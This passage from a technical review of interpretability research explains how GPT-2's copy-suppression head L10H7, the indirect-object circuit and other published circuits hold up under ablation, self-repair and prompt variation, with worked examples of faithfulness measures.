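After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love". L10H7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps make "war" the top prediction. In the Mary and John example, earlier heads copy "Mary" and L10H7 lowers its logit too, even though "Mary" is the correct answer. The reduction is too small to change the model's answer.

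McDougall and colleagues tested this on OpenWebText, an open re-creation of the text that GPT-2 trained on. They sampled from the 5% of positions where removing the head hurt the prediction most, which accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. About 80% of the samples fitted all three steps. The criteria were fairly loose. The word had to be among the ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten predictions the head lowered most.

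They then examined the head's weights. For 84.7% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the effective OV circuit shows that attending to the token makes it one of the ten most suppressed. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the", and there is little reason for a model to copy these just because they appeared earlier.

To test which tokens the head attends to, the researchers used a word's unembedding vector to stand in for a residual stream that predicts that word. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the predicted token received a higher attention score than any other token. The match was much weaker when they used ordinary token vectors for both the query and the key, so the head responds to what the model is predicting and not just to repeated words. They needed this comparison because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, and the head might simply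 have been attending to vectors that resemble its input.

Finally, they checked the output on real text, using pairs of tokens where the head put more than 10% of its attention on the earlier one. In 78.2% of these pairs, the earlier token was among the ten that the head lowered most, which is close to the 84.7% from the weights. In 42% of pairs, the earlier token was among those ten but the head lowered another token more. Nine times out of ten, that other token was a variant of the same word, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

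### Removing everything else

These checks show that copy suppression happens on ordinary text, but not how much of the head's work it accounts for. To measure that, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and looked at how much of the head's effect remained.

They kept only the part of each earlier token's vector in the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They did this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the other tokens' vectors with averages. After "All's fair in love and", the restricted output does little more than suppress "love".

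They compared the result with mean ablation of the head's whole direct contribution to the logits. To measure how far each edit moved the model's predictions, they used the KL divergence,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the edited model's. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The share of the effect explained is

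$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

with both divergences averaged over the text. Here is a single position with invented probabilities:

| Version of the model | "war" | "love" | All other tokens | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Only copy suppression kept | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.036 |
| Direct contribution removed | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.139 |

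The explained share is 1 − 0.036/0.139, or about 74%.

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect on OpenWebText. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only which tokens it reads from gave 95.2%, so most of the shortfall comes from restricting what it writes. McDougall and colleagues also sorted positions into 100 groups by how much damage removing the head did. In the group with the most damage, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect, more than it did overall.

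The 95.2% is less impressive than it looks because the test starts from the head's real attention weights instead of predicting them. It discards the weights that play no part in the explanation, but keeping the permitted 5% of tokens in a 1,000-token passage still leaves 50. A stricter version recalculated the attention to each token using only how strongly the residual stream predicted that token. It recovered only 25% of the effect, even though it left the head's output alone. The figure rose to 61% after the researchers included related words and fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 in total, so much of the improvement comes from curve fitting.

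Something else in the residual stream also affects where the head attends. In the sentences about Mary and John, it comes from the same heads that copy the name, so it probably accompanies the prediction, but McDougall and colleagues could not say what it represents. They acknowledge that they don't explain "precisely when or how much copy suppression is activated in different contexts". Someone who knew only their description could make a good guess at which word the head would suppress in a new sentence, but not at how strongly the head would suppress it.

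### The unexplained quarter

Some of the missing 23% may be copy suppression too. When the head attends to "prisons" and lowers "prison", the test keeps only the part of the output that points along "prisons". The vectors for such pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, so the test discards much of a reduction that most people would call copy suppression. The stricter attention test left a large error in 57 of 6,000 cases, and in 39 of those the head was attending most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues suspect that their calculation misses some suppression of names, rather than that the head is doing a separate job there. But they also say that the 61% result "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions", which they don't list.

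The explained share also depends on the measure:

| What the measure compares | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities (KL divergence) | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average size of the change in loss, ignoring its sign | 45% |

The 82% and 45% figures differ because L10H7 makes the prediction worse at almost as many positions as it makes it better, so its effects partly cancel when averaged with their signs. Suppose removing the head changes the loss by +0.30 at one position and −0.10 at another, while replacing it with the copy-suppression version changes the loss by +0.10 and −0.08. The average change falls from 0.10 to 0.01, so the explanation seems to cover 90% of the head's effect. Without the signs, the average falls only from 0.20 to 0.09, and the coverage is 55%. The 82% figure is the right one for how the head helps the model overall, while 45% is more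 relevant to what it does at each position. The 45% figure rises to 73.3% where the head affects the loss most.

KL divergence can also miss changes that affect the loss. If the head doubles the probability of the right word from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the loss falls by 0.69, but the KL divergence hardly changes. The copy-suppression version tends to lose effects like this, because it keeps only the suppression of words to which the model already gives high probability.

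These percentages also need a baseline above zero. McDougall and colleagues ran the same test on every head in layers 9 to 11, and many scored above 50%. L10H7 scored highest, so the test does distinguish it from the others, but a late head can keep much of its effect under these restrictions even if copy suppression isn't its main role. The percentages also cover only L10H7's direct effect on the logits, which accounts for most of its effect on the loss. Up to half of the rest goes through L11H10, another head that suppresses copies.

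Later work suggests that the broad description is useful. Some heads help a model state a known fact when the prompt contains a false one. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher found that these heads suppress copying in general rather than recognising false statements, since strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts. Their behaviour varied with the subject matter, however, and larger models had more specialised patterns.

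### What an average can hide

Ordinary text contains few examples of what a head rarely does, so an explanation can fail on those cases with little effect on the overall share it covers. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 positions, removing a head causes a divergence of 0.05 at 999 of them, and the explanation covers 77% of that divergence. At the remaining position, perhaps a line of code among news articles, the divergence is 0.20 and the explanation covers none of it. The overall share falls only from 77.0% to 76.7%, although the explanation fails completely at the position where removing the head has the largest effect.

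Studies of whole circuits have found failures like this even on narrow datasets. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested the published circuit for the task with Mary and John by comparing its predictions with GPT-2 small's on a million pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt was the input and the other supplied the replacement activations. The mean KL divergence was 5.15, but the largest was 14.64, and many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. Perhaps some part of the model outside the circuit responds to romantic objects. The dataset had only eight objects, so testing on it may have missed other exceptions.

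Prompts that the model gets wrong are another rare class of input. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits for the same task choose the same name as the full model. One circuit matched the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. In one of their test sets, the model erred on 225 of 26,000 prompts. At that error rate, the circuit would agree with the model 98.8% of the time while failing to reproduce about 85% of the model's errors.

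The 76.9% figure is compatible with L10H7 having a second function that rarely comes up, though it isn't evidence of one. Sorting positions by the size of the head's effect, as McDougall and colleagues did, would show if the explanation often fails where the effect is large. To find a rare failure, a researcher would also have to split the text by kind, such as code, lists and dialogue, and report the share for each.

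### Self-repair

All these percentages are based on the assumption that removing a component shows what it contributed. It may not, partly because backup heads can compensate for the missing component. Researchers call any such compensation by later parts of the model *self-repair*, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported it for whole attention layers while models recalled facts.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured on ordinary text how much the rest of a model compensates for an ablated head, which they call self-repair. They compared a head's direct effect (the amount it adds to the correct token's logit) with the drop in that logit after ablation. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. They ablated heads one at a time in several families of models and found self-repair in many of the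 later layers. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the prediction improved.

Some of this repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Take a correct token with a logit of 10, and a last-layer head that contributes 0.5 of it. If the rescaling after ablation is 2% stronger, the logit changes by

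$$0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$$

The model loses 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and treat this figure as a rough guide.

Another source is what they call anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They found individual neurons that behave like the second component, though the neurons varied from prompt to prompt.

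L10H7 does the same with copied words. If a researcher ablates the heads that copy "Mary", L10H7 has less to suppress and lowers "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues calculate that L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the self-repair in this task. Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which attend less to a name when earlier heads are already copying it. When those earlier heads are ablated, the backup heads attend to the name and copy it themselves.

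The backups can hide almost all of the damage from removing the main heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the three main name-copying heads changed GPT-2 small's logit difference, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

The name "self-repair" suggests that the model notices damage and reacts to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components like L10H7 only do what they always do. In GPT-2 small, they varied the signal from two of the name-copying heads gradually. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal was normal, at $\lambda = 0$ it favoured neither name, and at $\lambda = -1$ it favoured the wrong one. They then measured how much each later head contributed to the right answer. A head that switched on only after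 damage would show a flat line and then a jump. For seven of the ten later heads, the contribution instead followed something close to a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

with a negative slope $\gamma$ in every case. L10H7's slope was −0.886, seven times as steep as the next. So if an ablation takes $\lambda$ from 1 to 0, L10H7's contribution rises by about 0.89, simply because it has less to oppose. The test covers ten heads on one task, and a slightly curved line might fit as well, but the smooth response does count against a special reaction to damage.

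Ahmad and colleagues also show that the effect of mean ablation varies between prompts. On average, it put the signal from both heads near $\lambda = 0$. But ablating L9H6 pushed $\lambda$ outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of individual prompt pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9. Mean ablation can therefore remove the signal on one prompt and make it stronger on another, in either the original or the opposite direction.

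Most of these problems don't affect the 76.9% figure for L10H7, because McDougall and colleagues changed only the head's direct contribution to the logits, so later heads could not respond to the change. For the same reason, their figure leaves out what later heads do with L10H7's output. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is usually less of a problem for identifying which components matter than for measuring how much each one matters. A few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so an estimate that is somewhat too low rarely changes which ones are identified.

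### How suppression develops in training

McDougall and colleagues offered three possible reasons why heads like L10H7 form. The heads might keep the model from being overconfident, correct early layers that copy words too readily, or offset a side effect of using the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. If they form to correct copying, copying should appear before suppression or alongside it.

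In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked performance on the task with two names during the training of three Pythia models (160M, 410M and 1B parameters). All three did worse than chance for a time early in training. At its lowest point, the 160M model preferred the correct name on only 31.7% of prompts. Its loss on text from The Pile fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68 over the surrounding period, so the average loss on ordinary text did not show that the model was getting this task wrong.

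At that stage, a group of heads was already copying the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages, the logit difference improved in all three models. They also identified the head that most suppresses the repeated name at the end of training and traced it back through training. In the 160M model, that head gave the second mention of the name less than 1% of its attention at the low point, 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end. Putting the fully trained head's weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap to the final logit difference, and doing the same in the larger models closed 68% and 41%.

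The order fits the idea that suppression corrects indiscriminate copying, though it doesn't show that copying causes suppression to form. Two separately trained GPT-2 models developed in a similar order. In both, information about the repeated name was harmful early in training, when the future suppressing head had almost no effect. In OLMo, another open model, Dahiya and Blondin showed only that the information at the second mention changes from slightly harmful to very useful. They don't claim that these models share Pythia's mechanism.

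It is also unclear whether the Pythia heads do the same job as L10H7. L10H7 lowers the score of whichever name the earlier layers predict, which in this task is usually the right one, while the Pythia heads lower the score of the wrong name. Dahiya and Blondin chose the Pythia heads for their effect on the model's choice between two names. Showing that these heads suppress copied words in general would require running the model on ordinary text and measuring how much of their effect that description covers.

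## What happens to a circuit on prompts outside its template?

Researchers call the task with Mary, John and a drink *indirect object identification*. Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, and John is the subject, who gives it. GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of the prompts that Wang and colleagues wrote, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They proposed that the model follows three steps:

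1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

This is a precise enough description to test on new sentences. It even implies which sentences the model should fail on.

### The indirect object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads. It includes each head only at certain token positions, which comes to 1.1% of all the combinations of head and position. Its main groups roughly match the three steps:

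- *Duplicate-token heads* work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. A few induction heads produce a similar signal by another route.
- *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) work at the last token, "to". They read the signal from the second "John" and pass on information that makes later heads attend less to John.
- *Name-mover heads* also work at "to". They attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

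The circuit also contains the backup heads and heads, such as L10H7, that lower the correct name's logit. On its own, the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference.

The S-inhibition heads' signal has two parts. One identifies the name to avoid, and the other identifies the place where that name first appeared. To separate them, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from sentences where one or both parts were wrong. The resulting logit difference was roughly

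$$2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 when that part of the signal is correct and −1 when it points to the other person, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 when the name is an unrelated one. If only the position is reversed, the formula gives −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model preferred "John" even though the signal still contained the right name to avoid. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name, but the three steps don't include it.

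### Repeating the other name

In "John and Mary went to the shop. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to", both names occur twice. The second step removes both, leaving no name to output, so a model that followed the three steps could only choose at random.

Wang and colleagues tried sentences like this in their original paper. GPT-2 small's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. As a control, they used the same extra sentences but repeated John instead of Mary. The logit difference rose slightly to 3.64, so the drop came from repeating Mary rather than from the extra sentence.

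The description correctly predicted that GPT-2 would do worse on these prompts, but it overestimated how much worse. GPT-2 was right 76.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so it must be using something besides whether a name has been repeated.

Several other rules give the right answer on every prompt in the original dataset. The table compares three of them on sentences that begin "John and Mary" and end with John giving a drink.

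| Rule | Mary occurs once | Mary occurs twice | Mary occurs three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output the name that occurs only once | Mary | No answer | No answer |
| Output the less frequent name | Mary | Tie | John |
| Output the name that wasn't mentioned last | Mary | Mary | Mary |

Collecting more prompts of the first kind would never separate these rules, because a new prompt tests a description only if a plausible rival predicts a different result on it. Wang and colleagues also summarised the task as predicting "the name that isn't the subject of the last clause". This rule is equivalent to the three steps on their templates, but only this rule gives an answer on the sentence about tired Mary.

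None of the rules fits GPT-2's behaviour exactly. The last rule would always give the right answer, and the first would leave the model at chance. A weighted sum of several signals, like the one for position and name, could produce accuracy between the two.

### How the ablation gave away the answer

These results are about the full model. In 2024, another group of researchers ran the published circuit on prompts of this kind: *DoubleIO* prompts, which mention the indirect object twice, and *TripleIO* prompts, which mention it three times. A TripleIO prompt could be "John and Mary went to the shop. Mary was tired. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to". They also searched for a new circuit on each kind of prompt and compared it with the original.

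| Prompts | Faithfulness of the published circuit | Heads reused by the new circuit | Overlap in connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.895 | – | – |
| DoubleIO | 1.285 | All | 92% |
| TripleIO | 2.586 | All | 85% |

If the circuit carried out the three steps, it should have failed on both new kinds of prompt. Instead its faithfulness rose above 1. The researchers traced this to an effect that they called *S2 hacking*, where S2 is the second mention of the subject. It follows from how Wang and colleagues defined the circuit:

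1. The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at S2. To run it on a new sentence, the experimenter has to mark which token is S2, and so has to know already which person is the subject.
2. In the full model, these heads also respond to the second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads then attend to both repeated names, as Wang and colleagues had noticed, and the preference for Mary weakens.
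3. In the circuit, everything these heads do at the second "Mary" counts as outside the circuit. The experimenter replaces it with an average from other sentences, which removes the sign that Mary has been repeated.
4. The S-inhibition heads now find a clear signal only at the second "John". The name movers avoid John and copy Mary.

A third mention of Mary makes the task harder for the full model, but the ablation removes most of that effect on the circuit, in effect giving it the original task. The gap between the circuit and the full model therefore grows. A fairer test would include the duplicate-token heads at every repeated name, so that setting it up doesn't require knowing the answer.

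The new circuits are better evidence, because the search could have picked different heads but found the same ones with extra inputs. So GPT-2 still uses these heads when the second name is repeated. The three-step algorithm doesn't explain its behavior on these prompts, since the model usually answers correctly where the algorithm has no answer. Because of S2 hacking, the faithfulness scores are weak evidence for or against either conclusion.

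This positive result for the heads is also limited because the prompts were still short stories about two people and a gift. The overlap figures count shared heads and connections without measuring what information passes through them.

### Same heads, different signals

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, examined that information by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, starts from a head that strongly attends from one token to another and asks which earlier components caused it to:

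1. Split the residual stream at the attending token into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. Split the head's query-key matrix into separate directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a possible signal.
3. Estimate how much each signal adds to the attention weight.
4. Remove the strongest signals one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals count as the cause.
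5. Do the same for the attended token, then repeat the process for the earlier heads that produced the signals.

They built 3,000 prompts from 15 wordings, each in two name orders. In one order the receiver comes first ("Mary and John"), and in the other the giver does ("John and Mary"). For each prompt that the model answered correctly, they recorded which signals its circuit used. The distance between circuits $A$ and $B$ was the share of signals that they didn't have in common:

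$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits have 100 signals each and share 60, they use 140 different signals in total, and the distance is 1 − 60/140, or about 0.57.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear families, one for each name order, and the wording made little difference. (In Pythia-160M, the families followed the wording instead.) The families were clearer when the researchers compared signals than when they compared only heads and MLP layers. That is compatible with the circuit reusing all of its heads on DoubleIO, because the same heads can carry different information.

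The name mover L9H9 is the best example. It is active in both prompt families, but the typical signals that control its attention point in nearly unrelated or even opposing directions. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that a language model labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. L8H6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes a matching feature at "to", and L9H9 attends to "Kelly" because the two features match. When the receiver's name comes first, it isn't the second item, and the circuit relies on broader cues about parallel structure.

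This would help explain why the position signal was so strong in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Swapping the two names must change a signal that picks out a place in the sentence, but it needn't change one that picks out repeated names. In ordinary text, the feature also responded strongly to code with paired variables such as "ballX" and "ballY", so it isn't specific to people.

The labels are weaker evidence than the clusters. Franco and colleagues had one language model describe each signal and another judge whether the description fitted the text that produced the strongest responses better than it fitted random text. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed this test, but a description can pass without being correct. The researchers call the labels suggestive. The method also doesn't trace signals back through MLP layers, so the circuit omits whatever caused an MLP layer to produce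 a signal.

Wang and colleagues' dataset already included both name orders, so their single circuit averaged over two families of prompts. *Query Circuits* also looks for a separate circuit for each prompt, including multiple-choice questions. On average, 1.3% of a model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on a question.

### Failures inside the template

The hardest prompts for a circuit can also come from its own template. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the indirect object circuit's worst cases, they often used ablation sentences with a different place and object from those in the prompt. They allowed this because the place and object shouldn't matter if the model just removes repeated names.

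When they kept the place and object the same, as in the original dataset, the average divergence from the model fell from 5.15 to 0.59. Much of the error in the main test therefore came from words that have no role in the three steps. The maximum divergence was still 8.83. In all ten of the worst examples they list for this version, the model predicted the receiver and the circuit predicted the giver. In one, Jacob gives a necklace while he is with Stephen, and the circuit's top answer is "Jacob".

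Their suggestion that romantic objects activate some other part of the model is only partly convincing. Six of the ten worst cases in the main test involved a kiss or a necklace, but the other four involved a basketball.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that the object matters. The published circuit reproduces few of GPT-2's errors. They added heads to it at particular positions, choosing additions that helped it make the same mistakes as the model. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors on new prompts, up from 14.2%. Its agreement with the model on prompts the model got right fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. With random additions of the same kind, it never reproduced more than 41.3% of the errors.

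This gave the researchers 137 newly reproduced errors. They replaced what the added heads read from the object with what those heads would have read if the object had been a snack. With the rest of the sentence unchanged, the circuit now gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the experiment with the S-inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object often affects the answer through the S-inhibition heads, which are supposed to mark the repeated name. The researchers don't know which property of the object is responsible.

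Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested two other published circuits in the same way. One of these circuits, from a small attention-only model, predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. It often failed when the replacement activations came from a function with an argument called "file", because it tended to predict "file" even though that word wasn't in the actual prompt.

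The other handles sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", which GPT-2 small has to complete with a later year. This *greater-than* circuit did much better, with an average divergence of 0.08 and a maximum of 0.60 under matched replacements. Even in the ten worst cases of the harder test, its top answer matched the model's. Divergence was high in those cases because the real prompt had a late year such as 1694, which allows few answers, while the replacement had an early one such as 1601, which allows nearly all of them.

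These searches were random. The paper calculates that 1,049 independent samples are enough to set an upper limit on the 99th percentile of the divergence with 95% confidence, if the researcher uses a slightly higher percentile of the sample as the limit. But that leaves the worst 1% unbounded, and the guarantee covers only the distribution that the samples came from.

### Answer letters in Chinchilla

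The choice of new prompts mattered just as much in a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions on six topics from MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions with options labelled A to D. They examined how the model finds the letter that goes with the right answer, and left aside how it works out which answer is right. Finding the letter is itself difficult. A 7-billion-parameter version of the model chose the right letter 26% of the time, which is about chance, while the 70-billion-parameter version did so 68% of the time.

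They found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) that together accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter's logit. Some of the heads were *correct-letter heads*, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct option and copy it.

To find out how these heads choose a letter, the researchers looked at the heads' queries (from the end of the prompt) and keys (from the four letters). After they subtracted the averages, three dimensions captured 65 to 80% of the remaining variation. Using only those three worked as well as using every dimension. The researchers guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list. The query would then represent something like "the third item", and the head would attend to the letter whose key matched.

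On ordinary questions, however, the third item is always C, so a head that looks for the letter C would behave exactly like one that looks for the third item. The number of dimensions doesn't distinguish them either. Four points whose average is zero always fit into three dimensions, because the fourth is minus the sum of the other three. This holds whether the keys encode places, letters or anything else that takes four values.

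The researchers therefore changed the prompts. They took two questions with different correct options and computed the heads' attention on the second question using only the three dimensions. Then they inserted that attention into the model's run on the first question and checked whether the output moved towards the second question's answer.

| Change to the prompts | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the options | No significant difference |
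| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | The model did poorly, and the heads didn't seem to contribute |

Changing the punctuation and the introductory sentence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict success. Lieberum and colleagues also found largely the same components on invented questions that needed no factual knowledge, but the labels were still A to D, so that test doesn't distinguish between them either.

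The method's partial recovery with random letters suggests that the dimensions encode a mixture of an item's place and the identity of the letters A to D. If they encoded only place, changing the letters should have made no difference, and if they encoded only identity, the method should have failed completely. In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys and queries for new labels pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, which makes the match weaker. Another possible reason, according to the researchers, is that the model saw so many lists labelled A to D in training that a general feature for list items works best on those.

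The numbers could also have separated the two explanations, but the model couldn't do the task well enough for the result to mean much.

Lieberum and colleagues wrote their account as a short program that finds the item number, looks up its label and outputs it. They warn that the program is only a first approximation, and that the model might behave differently when the labels are 1, 2, C and D. The program would treat these labels like any others, but the keys for numbers were shorter than those for letters, so the real heads might favour C and D even when the right answer is 1 or 2.

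## How often does a circuit found on one wording work on another?

In most of the tests in the last section, researchers looked for prompts that break a single published circuit. These tests show that a circuit can fail on new prompts, but not how often. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes earlier checks of the greater-than circuit and an arithmetic circuit on reworded prompts as mostly qualitative. To measure how often circuits fail, Rai and colleagues later wrote 32 versions of four tasks, searched for a separate circuit on each version, and tested the circuits on each other's prompts.

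### 136 pairs of prompt sets

The four tasks were:

- *Indirect object identification* (7 versions). The versions change the order of the names, use the passive, add a third person or an extra sentence, or replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".
- *Entity binding* (17 versions). The model reads that the medicine is in box D and the rose in box C, and should then complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". The versions change the number of items, which item the question is about, the punctuation, or the labels on the boxes.
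- *Addition* (5 versions), with two or three numbers, in symbols or in words.
- *Sequence completion* (3 versions). A list of names repeats and breaks off, and the model continues it, a task usually credited to induction heads. The versions change how much of the earlier list the model has to match.

Rai and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They included addition only for Llama because the other two models were too inaccurate at it, and they excluded entity binding for GPT-2 for the same reason. They compared two versions only if they differed in one respect, which left 136 pairs across the three models.

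For each version, they estimated how much every connection in the model affected the answer, averaged the estimates over 600 prompts, and kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit. They then measured faithfulness on 200 other prompts. To see whether the circuit from version $i$ works on version $j$, they calculated its shortfall

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on prompts $D$. The borrowed circuit thus competes with the one found on version $j$ itself. The transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than a noise floor, which is how far two scores for the same circuit can differ just because of which test prompts happen to be in the sample. The median floor was 0.056.

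These circuits include a component at every token position, so the ablation can't reveal who the subject is. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes S2 hacking, in which the ablation did reveal the subject.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
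| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 | 101 |
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 | 21 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 | 136 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. That figure mostly reflects entity binding, which supplied three quarters of the pairs, partly because its seven list lengths produce 21 pairs in each model. Without entity binding, 15 of 35 pairs transferred both ways. Sequence completion had a perfect score, but it does not test rewording, because all three versions are bare lists of names.

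Indirect object identification is the most worrying case, since so much of the literature relies on it. In GPT-2 small, no pair of wordings had circuits that transferred in both directions, even when only the order of the names differed. On prompts that mention the giver first, the circuit found on receiver-first prompts scored 0.52, while the circuit found on giver-first prompts scored 0.85. On receiver-first prompts, the borrowed circuit scored almost as well as the original (0.55 against 0.59). Rai and colleagues repeated this test with a slower method that ablates each connection directly instead of estimating its effect, and the asymmetry remained. The borrowed circuit scored 0.54 against 0.94 on giver-first prompts, and 0.93 against 0.87 on receiver-first prompts.

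### The seven pairs that failed both ways

When the circuits found on two versions of a task each fail on the other version, Rai and colleagues treat this as their strongest evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for the two. Replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y" caused this two-way failure in all three models. It also occurred in Llama between prompts with a third person and prompts with an extra sentence. The other three cases were in entity binding, and each involved questions about the last of eight items.

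Some of these failures are by small margins. In Qwen, the circuit for the last item scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth item, where the local circuit scored 0.98. That shortfall of 0.059 barely exceeds the noise floor of 0.053. The smaller of the two shortfalls is more than twice the floor in only three of the seven pairs.

In the better direction of each of these seven pairs, the borrowed circuit still reached at least 80% of the local circuit's score. Circuits from a different task usually did far worse, and some scored below zero. So even in these pairs, the two circuits seem to share a large part of their mechanism.

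The noise floor also covers only the choice of test prompts. It doesn't account for the chance that the search would have found a better or worse circuit from another 600 prompts. When Rai and colleagues split one version's data in half and searched each half, the two circuits had an overlap of 0.58, meaning that 58% of the connections found in at least one circuit were in both. (Two random circuits of this size would have an overlap of 0.026.) The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that failed both ways. Overlap is therefore almost useless for predicting whether a pair will transfer in one direction or two.

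### What a one-way transfer can mean

The largest asymmetry was in Qwen's answers about lists of eight items. The table shows the faithfulness of three kinds of circuit for questions about items at different positions in the list.

| Item the question is about | Circuit found on the same item | Circuit found on the 1st item | Circuit found on the 8th item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
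| 2nd | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| 3rd | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 4th | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 5th | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 6th | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 7th | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 8th | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

On questions about the last item, the circuit found on those questions scores 0.93, while the circuit found on questions about the first item scores 0.27. (Rai and colleagues attribute the 0.93 to the first-item circuit on its own prompts, but their full results give 0.80 for that case.) Most of the drop comes between the seventh item and the eighth, which is the last. The overlap between circuits falls more steadily, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and last.

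Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for one-way transfer. One version's mechanism may contain the other's, or the two may be distinct mechanisms that partly overlap. Their tables suggest a third explanation, that the search found a poor circuit for one of the versions. In Qwen, the circuit found on three-item lists scored only 0.41 on three-item lists. It scored between 0.40 and 0.82 on other lengths, so its score hardly fell on new prompts. But the circuits found on those lengths scored much higher there, so every transfer from three items counts as a failure. Every transfer to three items counts as a success because 0.41 is easy to beat. This circuit accounts for six of Qwen's 39 one-way pairs in entity binding, and all six can be explained without a second mechanism.

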